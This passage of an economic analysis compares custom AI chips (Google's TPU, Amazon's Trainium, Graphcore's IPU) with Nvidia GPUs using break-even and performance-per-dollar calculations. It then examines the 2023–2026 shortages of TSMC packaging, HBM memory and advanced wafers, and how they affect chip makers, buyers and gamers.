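Like the GB300 comparison, this one sets Google's procurement cost against a price that includes Nvidia's profit, which Epoch AI warns favours the TPU. If Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75% on the H100, the chip costs Nvidia around $6,500 to supply, and the TPU's lead in performance per dollar shrinks from 5.9 times to about 1.5 times. At the same margin, the v6e loses its 2.5-fold lead over the GB300, which then offers about 1.6 times the v6e's performance per dollar. These figures are rough because Nvidia's margin differs between products.

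The measure also favours the v6e because it counts only arithmetic. The v6e has half the H100's memory bandwidth, so its lead in bandwidth per dollar is about 3 times instead of 5.9, even with the TPU priced at cost. Bandwidth per dollar is often the more relevant comparison for generating text.

Google still benefits from the low price, because it pays about $4,100 per chip, not $26,000. It has also bought more than enough chips to cover the cost of designing them. Epoch AI estimates that Google had spent about $10 billion on the v6e by the end of 2025, which would buy about 2.4 million chips. In the break-even example, a $500 million accelerator twice as good as a GPU needed only about 130,000 chips to break even.

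An outside customer also pays for Google's and Broadcom's profit. If their combined margins doubled the price of a v6e to $8,200, the chip would still offer about 1.3 times the GB300's performance per dollar, before the cost of adapting software. Actual prices are secret. Anthropic's supplier contracts are public, but the company blacked out the price of each TPU pod.

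## Amazon's Trainium and Graphcore's IPU: custom chips with and without a guaranteed buyer

Amazon and the British start-up Graphcore both designed chips to compete with Nvidia's GPUs for neural-network work. Amazon could put its chips in its own data centres, and it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which needed enormous amounts of computing. Graphcore had to find a customer for every chip. Almost nobody bought them, even though in 2021 they offered roughly the same saving over GPUs that Amazon now advertises for Trainium2.

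### When a buyer should replace its GPUs

Suppose a company can either buy GPUs or have its own chip made. If each custom chip does q times the useful work of a GPU, N custom chips replace qN GPUs, which would have cost qN × G. The custom chips cost N × c, plus a one-time cost F for design and software. The two bills are equal at

break-even volume = F/(q × G − c)

If F = $1 billion, q = 0.7, G = $40,000 and c = $10,000, each custom chip replaces $28,000 worth of GPUs and saves $18,000, so the company recovers its $1 billion after about 56,000 chips. This model, unlike Thompson and Spanuth's, compares two chips on the same day and leaves out the better GPU that will be on sale a year later.

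Real figures exist for everything except F, which chip designers rarely publish, so the table keeps it at $1 billion. Epoch AI's performance figures, combined with the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, imply that Amazon paid about $4,000 for a Trainium2. For the next generation, EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) puts the total cost of running a chip at $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300. Over four years of continuous use, that comes to $37,000 and $81,000.

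| | Invented example | Trainium2 or H100, purchase cost | Trainium3 or GB300, total cost over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | $40,000 | $26,000 | $81,000 |
| c | $10,000 | $4,000 | $37,000 |
| Chips needed if q = 1 | 33,000 | 45,000 | 23,000 |
| q = 0.7 | 56,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| q = 0.5 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 270,000 |
| q = 0.4 | 170,000 | 160,000 | never |
| q = 0.3 | 500,000 | 260,000 | never |

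A good chip can still be worthwhile if it turns out slightly worse than planned, but as q × G approaches c, the saving per chip approaches zero and the volume needed to break even rises steeply. Poor performance raises that volume most in the last column, because even a slow chip needs a server, a network and electricity. A Trainium3 that did less than 45% of a GB300's work would lose money at any volume.

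As with the TPU, most of the incentive comes from Nvidia's profit. A $40,000 GPU costs Nvidia only about $10,000 to supply, so a customer can save money with a chip that is clearly worse. Nvidia could take this incentive away by cutting its price. If it charged $20,000, a 50% margin, the custom chip in the example would need 250,000 units to break even instead of 56,000. But Nvidia has little reason to earn less on every GPU while customers want more GPUs than it can deliver.

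### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, reportedly for about $350 million. The team began with Nitro, which handles networking and security in Amazon's servers, and then designed general-purpose processors called Graviton. Both went into data centres that Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was building anyway. The team had years of practice getting chips made and installed by the time it released its first training chip.

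| Generation | Available from | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Most chips linked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | 2022 | 190 | 190 | 32 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Trainium2 | 2024 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 | 2.9 | 64 |
| Trainium3 | 2025 | 671 | 2,520 | 144 | 4.9 | 144 |
| Trainium4 | late 2027 (planned) | – | – | 288 | 24.5 | 1,152 |

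Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2 at 16 bits. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, add that it runs at the same speed at 4 bits as at 8, so using numbers shorter than 8 bits doesn't speed up arithmetic. Amazon now aims to give Trainium4 ten times Trainium3's computing speed, up from a target of six times a year earlier, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). The sixfold target was for 4-bit arithmetic, with a threefold gain at 8 bits, so the new target is probably for 4 bits as well.

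Trainium2 owes its success to one customer, Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and built a huge cluster for it, Project Rainier. Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* describes the cluster as having up to a million Trainium2 chips. Anthropic now runs its Claude models on more than a million of them, according to Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's own site. Based on their specifications, a million Trainium2s match about 670,000 H100s, which would have cost over $17 billion, compared with about $4 billion for the Trainium2s. Even if Amazon spent several billion dollars on development, Anthropic alone was enough to pay for it.

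Anthropic also reduced Amazon's software problem. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic writes its own low-level programs for Trainium2, so Amazon didn't need a finished substitute for CUDA before it could sell the chip in volume. SemiAnalysis had argued in September 2025 that winning an anchor customer like Anthropic mattered more to Amazon's chip business than advanced software did.

Amazon doesn't publish Trainium's revenue. Its chip business, which includes Graviton, reached an annual revenue rate of more than $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a seventh of AWS's total. This is hard to compare with Nvidia's sales because Amazon rents out its chips and collects the money over years. In April, when the rate was $20 billion, Amazon said it would have been about $50 billion if the business had sold that year's chips outright.

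Future orders are much larger. Converge Digest reports that customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium by the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic has signed up for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and OpenAI for 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Amazon expects Trainium to reduce its investment spending by tens of billions of dollars a year.

Amazon also plans to sell Trainium to companies that run their own data centres. 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying sales will start at the end of 2027. Since December 2025, the chip unit has reported directly to Jassy instead of to the head of AWS (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Xie, Ahmad and Chu think rivals' markups are so large that Amazon has plenty of room to undercut their prices.

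### Graphcore

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016 and called their chip an intelligence processing unit (IPU). The second version, from 2020, has 1,472 cores, each with its own program and its own small memory on the chip. A GPU's cores work in groups that follow the same instructions, which wastes capacity when neighbouring calculations take different paths. Graphcore expected neural networks to become more irregular, with many connections missing, which would have suited the IPU well.

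On-chip memory is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so the IPU had only 0.9 gigabytes of it. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented two months before Graphcore announced the chip, needs 350 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits. Storing them in on-chip memory would take about 390 IPUs, while five of Nvidia's A100 GPUs could hold them in HBM. Graphcore's systems also had ordinary memory outside the chip, but it was far slower than HBM.

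The IPU did fairly well on the neural networks of its time. MLPerf is an industry contest that measures how long a system takes to train a network to a set accuracy. In December 2021, 16 IPUs trained the image network ResNet-50 in 28.3 minutes, while Nvidia's server with eight A100s took 29.1 minutes. Each IPU was therefore about half as fast as an A100 on this task, although its peak speed was 80% as high. Graphcore listed its 16-chip system at about $150,000, which it said was half the price of Nvidia's server. In an earlier round that year, Graphcore claimed 1.6 times Nvidia's performance per dollar on ResNet-50 and 1.3 times on the language model BERT.

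Amazon claims about the same lead for Trainium2, roughly 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which would cut a customer's bill by 23%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on GPUs would save $230 million, easily enough to pay a team to rewrite its software, but one that spends $1 million would save only $230,000, less than a good engineer costs. Graphcore therefore needed very large customers, most likely the cloud companies. Google and Amazon had their own chips, and Microsoft offered IPUs in its cloud from 2019 but later dropped them.

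Graphcore raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in December 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million. At the list price of about $9,400 per chip, that revenue equals fewer than 300 IPUs. If half the price had been gross profit, Graphcore would have had to sell around 150,000 IPUs to earn back the $700 million. SoftBank bought the company in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. SoftBank got an experienced design team for less than the team had cost to build, but the earlier investors as a group lost money.

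Groq and Cerebras, two American start-ups that also relied on fast on-chip memory, did better. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which focused on generating text quickly, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had helped to start Google's TPU. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from it. Neither start-up had a large cloud business of its own, so a guaranteed buyer isn't strictly necessary, though Cerebras came close to having one in G42.

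### When models change faster than chips

Chip designers must predict what future models will need, and q falls if they are wrong. Suppose q for the custom chip in the first example starts at 0.7 and drops to 0.4 halfway through the chip's life. The average is then 0.55, and the break-even volume rises from 56,000 to 83,000. If q drops to 0.3 before the chip ships, the break-even volume is 500,000.

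Trainium2 ran into a mild version of this problem. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Amazon's Ergo model has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion for each token, which passes through 8 of 256 experts. The experts sit on different chips, and any chip may have to send data to any other. Trainium2 links 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid that wraps around at the edges, with direct connections only between neighbours. A message to a randomly chosen chip crosses three links on average and up to six, and it takes up capacity on each of them.

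Amazon therefore added switches to most Trainium3 systems, so that any chip can send data to any other without going through neighbouring chips. Patel and colleagues say that this improves performance per dollar on mixture-of-experts models. Amazon could make the change because the network is separate from the chip, whereas Graphcore couldn't have added HBM to finished IPUs.

A custom chip's narrowness is a bigger problem for researchers than for companies that only run finished models. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, explain that researchers constantly try new model designs and need software that supports all kinds of operations. Trainium's software was long weak in this respect. Users of PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks, had to rewrite parts of their training programs for it. Now they can in theory switch most programs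 from Nvidia's chips by changing one word. Chen and Patel liked the new software but ran into several bugs, and they consider it nowhere near as mature as Nvidia's CUDA.

A company that makes both chips and models can also fit the model to the chip. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design very conservative, with no architectural innovation since early 2025. A stable design is easier for a chip team to work with. Amazon developed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, a system that adds a second chip with fast on-chip memory to Trainium3. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Trainium3 reads the prompt and the new chip then generates the answer. This raises Ergo's speed from 400 tokens a second to as many as 2,200. Graphcore's kind of memory has proved very useful, though mainly as an addition to a chip with HBM.

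### Why the cheapest chips took 5% of the money

In late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar on paper, and Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times, according to Epoch AI. Yet buyers spent only $3.0 billion on the two chips in the last quarter of that year, or 5% of the $60 billion in chip spending in Epoch AI's data.

Part of the puzzle comes from measuring share in dollars, which understates the share of performance that cheap chips provide. Trainium2 and the v6e provided 11% of the performance sold that quarter, calculated by multiplying each chip's spending by its performance per dollar. The 5% also leaves out Google's other TPUs. Spending on the v6e had fallen by almost half since the previous quarter, probably because Google was moving on to Ironwood.

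The H100 is also a poor comparison, because buyers spent just $0.6 billion on it and the related H200 that quarter, compared with $32 billion on the GB300. Against the GB300, Trainium2's lead shrinks from 4.4 times to 1.9 times. Only Amazon gets this lead, since Epoch AI prices Trainium, like the TPU, near its owner's cost. Amazon's customers pay rent that includes Amazon's profit, which is why Amazon advertises a 30% advantage rather than a 90% one. Many of these customers would save nothing after paying to adapt their software.

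Customers who did want to switch had trouble judging how fast the chips really were. Epoch AI uses peak speeds, and Amazon hadn't submitted Trainium2 to the usual public benchmarks. The first good independent evidence came a year later, for Trainium3. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding assistants on different chips and found that Trainium3 gave more performance for its total cost than any of the others except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin.

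EconoTimes reports that Trainium3 delivers up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar. Almost all of this lead comes from cost, since the GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour and Trainium3 did only 4% more work. Trainium3's speed is still impressive, because the test used 4-bit numbers, at which its peak speed is less than a fifth of the GB300's. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium can use its full memory bandwidth even when it fetches data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do.

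But the lead applies to one model at the most favourable setting. In the slowest tenth of cases, users also waited 4.5 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 1.8 on the GB300. The cost figures again reflect what Amazon pays, not what its customers pay.

Supply also limited the share. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reported in late 2025 that customers had reserved all of the Trainium2 capacity and that a few large ones were using most of it. Spending on the chip had risen in every quarter since early 2024, from $60 million to $1.3 billion. Nvidia had secured parts on a much larger scale, with almost $100 billion of purchase commitments to its suppliers by the spring of 2026.

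The price basis is probably the most important of these explanations, because it removes most of the apparent price advantage for everyone except Amazon and Google. Limited supply explains why even those two couldn't replace Nvidia's chips faster. Software mainly determined which customers could switch, and companies like Anthropic were able to.

### Huang's objections

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether custom chips threatened the company. Patel suggested that a custom chip could be up to 70% worse than a GPU and still compete, since Nvidia's margin is 70%. Huang replied that suppliers of custom chips earn margins of about 65% and questioned how much buyers would really save, according to a transcript by The Transcript Desk.

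Under the formula, if two chips cost the same to manufacture, one sold at a 65% margin is only 14% cheaper than one sold at 70%. The custom chip then needs a q of at least 0.86, whereas a q of 0.3 would be enough if its designer paid no margin. Huang's point may hold for some of Broadcom's customers, but it is much weaker for Amazon, which bargains hard with its suppliers and buys the parts for most of its Trainium3 chips directly. According to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, Amazon's design partners, Alchip and Marvell, make far less on Trainium than Broadcom does on its custom chips. Epoch AI also assumes that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners typically earn lower margins than Nvidia.

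Huang also said that no platform offered better performance for its total cost than Nvidia's, and that Google and Amazon avoided public benchmarks because they couldn't prove otherwise. Seven months later, both the TPU and Trainium3 were on InferenceX, the benchmark he had named, with costs per token similar to or lower than the GB300's. But Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin, which Trainium3 doesn't beat. This fits another of Huang's arguments, that Nvidia releases a much better chip every year and few custom-chip teams can keep up. Trainium4 is due about a year after Vera Rubin.

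Huang's argument about programmability is harder to settle. He said that the biggest gains come from new algorithms, which are easier to invent on a flexible chip, and that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI company's software. Doubling the GPU's useful speed halves q, which raises the break-even volume in the first example from 56,000 chips to 250,000. Amazon's engineers can also improve Trainium's software, which probably has more room to improve.

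Huang attributed all of the growth in TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic, which he called "a unique instance, not a trend". He blamed himself for this, because Google and Amazon had invested early in Anthropic in return for its use of their chips, while Nvidia had not seen that AI companies needed such investments. Orders since then only partly support his claim. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that demand for TPUs comes from nearly 100 customers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), but Alphabet doesn't say how much each is buying.

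Trainium's two largest customers have promised to use 7 gigawatts of capacity, of which Anthropic still accounts for 5 and OpenAI for 2. Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it is still helping to finance its largest buyers, as Nvidia does.

Amazon still buys from Nvidia too. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that AWS will install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Huang says most of the Nvidia chips at AWS serve outside customers, who already have software for them. But Jassy said in October that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year. If about a million of those are Nvidia's, more than half of the accelerators Amazon installs are probably its own.

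## Packaging and memory: the manufacturing shortages of 2023 to 2026

Nvidia, Google and Amazon compete for customers but depend on the same few factories. TSMC makes the processors for all three companies' main AI chips and attaches the memory, which comes from only three suppliers. These factories have struggled to fill all their orders since 2023, so a chip company's sales depend partly on how much factory capacity it reserved.

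### From design to server

| Stage | Usual time | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2–3 years | Nvidia, AMD, Google and its partners, Amazon |
| Processor wafers | 3–5 months | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | about 6 months, alongside the wafers | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging, testing and assembly | about 2 months | TSMC for most packaging; many firms for assembly |

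A foundry makes dozens of copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, which is then cut into dies. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processes, and wafer fabrication takes place roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packaging roughly eight weeks before.

Meanwhile, a memory company makes HBM from specially designed dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. It stacks 8 or 12 of these dies on a base die and connects them with wires that run vertically through the silicon.

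TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the dies and the memory. Extra processor dies can't be made into accelerators without the memory and packaging to go with them.

### Why packaging and memory ran short first

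Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and PCs used most of the remaining wafers. An AI company that needed more wafers could try to outbid a phone maker, but packaging had few buyers outside AI, so TSMC had to build more capacity.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The table combines Epoch AI's figures up to 2025 with later estimates from techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

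| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

A ninefold increase in three years is very fast for this industry. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. Packaging plants are also cheaper than wafer plants. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, with 70–80% going to advanced wafer processes and 10–20% to packaging, testing and a few other items combined, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Packaging equipment takes at least seven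 to nine months to arrive.

HBM output also grew quickly, at first largely because memory companies moved production from ordinary DRAM. By Micron's estimates, which Epoch AI uses, the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. But Micron has said that one recent generation of HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same number of bits. The next generations will need larger dies and more layers of wiring, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

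### How many accelerators the factories can make

The number of accelerators that a supply of wafers allows is

accelerators per year = 12 × wafers per month × AI's share × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield

Epoch AI puts the supply of 3–5 nm wafers for chips sold in 2025 at 3.2–3.5 million, or about 280,000 a month. Suppose every AI chip resembled Nvidia's B200, with two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A wafer has the area of 88 such dies, but only about 64 fit because the wafer is round. Suppose also that 70% of them work, counting those that Nvidia can sell with a few cores switched off. Packaging now succeeds more than 98% of the time, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. With AI's share at 12%, this gives

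12 × 280,000 × 0.12 × 64 × 0.7 ÷ 2 × 0.98 = 8.9 million accelerators per year

The actual number was different because many AI chips are smaller than a B200 and some of the output went into inventory. The table shows what happens if AI takes more of the same wafers. It assumes that a packaging wafer holds 15 of these accelerators and that each needs eight HBM stacks.

| AI's share of advanced wafers | Accelerators per year | CoWoS wafers needed per month | HBM stacks needed per year |
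|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9 million | 50,000 | 72 million |
| 25% | 18 million | 105,000 | 150 million |
| 50% | 37 million | 209,000 | 300 million |
| 100% | 74 million | 418,000 | 600 million |

Reaching the level in the first row takes 50,000 packaging wafers a month, almost exactly what TSMC averaged over the period. Extra processor wafers would therefore have gone to waste in 2025 for lack of packaging. TSMC should reach about 130,000 packaging wafers a month by the end of 2026, at which rate AI could use 31% of the 2025 wafer supply. At the 260,000 a month planned for 2028, it could use 62%. As TSMC fixes the packaging shortage, it will need to find far more processor wafers.

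Larger accelerators make this harder. A chip with four dies instead of two uses twice as many wafers, which halves the number of accelerators in the table, though each should do more work.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Each wafer in the example yields about 22 accelerators. The same wafer could yield about 575 phone processors, if each measures 100 square millimetres and 90% of them work. Each additional accelerator therefore takes the place of about 26 phone processors.

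TSMC can make this switch quickly if both chips use the same manufacturing process and the accelerator's design is ready. It starts different wafers on the same machines, and the finished accelerators reach customers five to seven months later. The change is well under way at 3 nm. Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that AI customers would take about 60% of 3 nm output that year and 86% in 2027.

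Moving capacity between processes is harder. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm production, and it can shift some work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. But a customer can't move a finished design to another process or foundry without redoing much of it. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says it takes about five years to choose a technology, design for it and reach high-volume production. Samsung's foundry offers limited relief, because it expects more orders for its 8 nm and newer processes next year than it can fill.

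Phone makers have also reserved capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging, although Amazon's chip team recently got more 3 nm wafers. TSMC has good reason to keep serving phone makers, because they were buying its newest processes long before AI companies wanted them and may keep buying them if AI demand drops.

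New plants take longer. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC gave these dates for 3 nm production:

- a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- its second plant in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027
- another plant in Tainan, newly announced, in the first half of 2028
- its second plant in Japan in 2028

The newly announced plant will take at least 14 months, even though TSMC knows the process well and already operates on the site. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, but phone chips will use part of it.

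### What is shortest in late 2026

During 2026, TSMC gave different accounts of whether its own supply was limiting AI. In January it named its wafer supply as the main bottleneck, ahead of electric power (statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In June, Wei said "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). It expects supply to be even tighter in 2027.

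Outside estimates suggest the packaging shortage is easing. The research firm TrendForce, cited by techsoda, expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from 20% early in the year to 10% by the end.

The memory shortage looks much worse. SK hynix says that customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 at its target prices.

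Orders are a poor guide to demand, because a customer who expects to get half of an order may ask for twice as much as it needs. Wei believes his customers all tell him the truth about their needs, but says that "all the truth together is not a truth". What customers buy is better evidence. Some SK hynix customers are switching from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of 8, so that 1,200 dies make 150 stacks instead of 100. They can then build up to 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory unless the dies hold more. They would not accept this if memory were easy to get. HBM is therefore probably the tightest constraint in late 2026, followed closely by 3 nm wafers and packaging.

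SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. Its M15X plant should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The company is constructing its next buildings early, but it will open their clean rooms (dust-free production areas) in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This protects it from the kind of glut that has repeatedly made memory prices collapse, but supply will grow more slowly than it could.

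### What gamers pay

During the mining booms, gamers competed with miners for finished graphics cards, but now they compete with AI companies for the parts. Gaming cards don't need HBM or CoWoS, but their graphics memory is a type of DRAM, and memory companies can use much of the same factory space to make graphics memory or HBM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. In 2025, OpenAI alone reportedly reserved up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output.

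SK hynix's results give an idea of how far memory prices have risen. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating profit was 632% higher (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). If it shipped about 25% more memory, its average price was about 3.4 times as high, though this is a rough figure because SK hynix also sells more of its expensive products now. If a $600 graphics card contained $60 of memory before the increase, the same memory would now cost about $205, and the maker would have to charge $145 more to cover the difference.

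Processor dies are scarce too. The current GeForce cards and Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs use closely related TSMC processes. The GeForce RTX 5090 came out in early 2025 at $1,999 with one die of 750 square millimetres. A $40,000 B200 brings in $20,000 for each of its two slightly larger dies, ten times as much as the RTX 5090. Nvidia can't turn every gaming wafer into B200s because it lacks the memory and packaging, but it has little reason to make extra gaming cards when wafers are short.

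Higher prices could explain much of the 42% growth in Nvidia's Edge Computing business, which includes gaming, but Nvidia doesn't publish the number of cards it sells. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the shortage has also reduced profit margins for makers of phones, PCs and game consoles and made price increases hard to avoid. TSMC is planning cautiously for consumer chips because of rising component prices.

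The AI chip market grew out of GPUs that video game players first paid for, and it has left those players worse off, at least for now.

### Scarcity and performance per dollar

Memory is the largest part of what an AI chip costs to make. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that it rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The four big chip designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. SK hynix now has an operating margin of 80%, compared with 59% at TSMC. TSMC's Wei joked that he was jealous, but said the company wouldn't suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold because its customers couldn't survive that.

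If memory makes up 63% of a chip's cost and the price of HBM doubles, a Trainium2 that cost Amazon $4,000 would cost about $6,500, and its performance per dollar would fall by 39%. Nvidia's cost for a $40,000 GPU would rise from $10,000 to $16,300. If Nvidia added only the extra $6,300 to the price, performance per dollar would fall by 14%. Expensive memory can therefore reduce the advantage of custom chips, whose owners have no large profit margin to absorb the increase. If Nvidia instead raised its price enough to keep a 75% margin, its GPU's performance per dollar would also fall by 39%.

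Scarcity also slows the fall in the price of older chips. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who says an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. If its value had followed the long-term trend of falling 30% a year, it would have lost about two-thirds of it. Patel is describing what the chip can earn, and list prices for new chips may still be falling, but lower prices don't help buyers who can't get those chips.

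Companies that reserved capacity early are in a much better position. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its production in 2027 and 2028. The contracts keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, sees these agreements as a break, for now, from the memory industry's usual boom and bust. Samsung has similar contracts with 10 customers and is negotiating with 10 more. At TSMC, Nvidia's early orders reportedly left Google with less capacity than it wanted. A start-up like Graphcore would now need money for deposits as well as chip design, and might still have to wait behind larger customers.

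Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS to fall in 2027 and AMD's to rise. The reason is demand for general-purpose processors to run AI agents, because these processors now compete with accelerators for packaging.

### Could Google make as many chips as Nvidia?

Analysts at Fubon, a Taiwanese financial company, estimate that Google will deploy 12–15 million of its ninth-generation TPUs by 2028 (TechSpot, *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, 2026). They expect Nvidia to supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026. If the TPU forecast refers to yearly output, Google would need roughly four to five times Broadcom's recent rate of 800,000 TPUs a quarter.

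The new TPU will have four processor dies. If each is as large as Nvidia's and the yield is the same, 12–15 million TPUs would take 89,000–112,000 wafers a month, or 32–40% of the world's advanced wafer supply in 2025. Smaller dies would need far fewer wafers, and supply will have grown by 2028, but this would still be a very large order for one customer.

Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC alone can meet the forecast and see a possible role for Intel. Intel has its own packaging method, EMIB, and has reportedly won orders for millions of TPUs. Wei said in July that he would welcome such an alternative because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. But a package designed for EMIB doesn't work with the version of CoWoS that TSMC uses for large chips, so Google must choose between them before it knows which company will have capacity. Intel's packaging also doesn't solve the shortage of HBM. The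 forecast is possible, but it depends on Intel packaging far more chips than it has before and on Google getting enough memory.

### The 2024 estimate of the limit to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the world's chip factories could supply enough chips by 2030 to train AI with the computing power of 100 million H100s. This central estimate, with a range of 20–400 million, allowed for competing labs and for chips used for inference. Epoch AI assumed that production of GPU dies would grow by 30–100% a year, limited mainly by packaging and HBM, and that data-centre GPUs would take about 20% of advanced wafers.

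Packaging capacity has grown faster than TSMC's earlier plans suggested. Those plans implied about 87,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, but TSMC should reach about 130,000. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, partly because the chips are faster.

Epoch AI was right about packaging and HBM, but it didn't expect advanced wafers to become a main constraint. The two million H100s forecast for 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. Epoch AI did consider an extreme case in which GPUs took all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below, which would have allowed about ten times as much computing. The industry is now moving towards that case at 3 nm.

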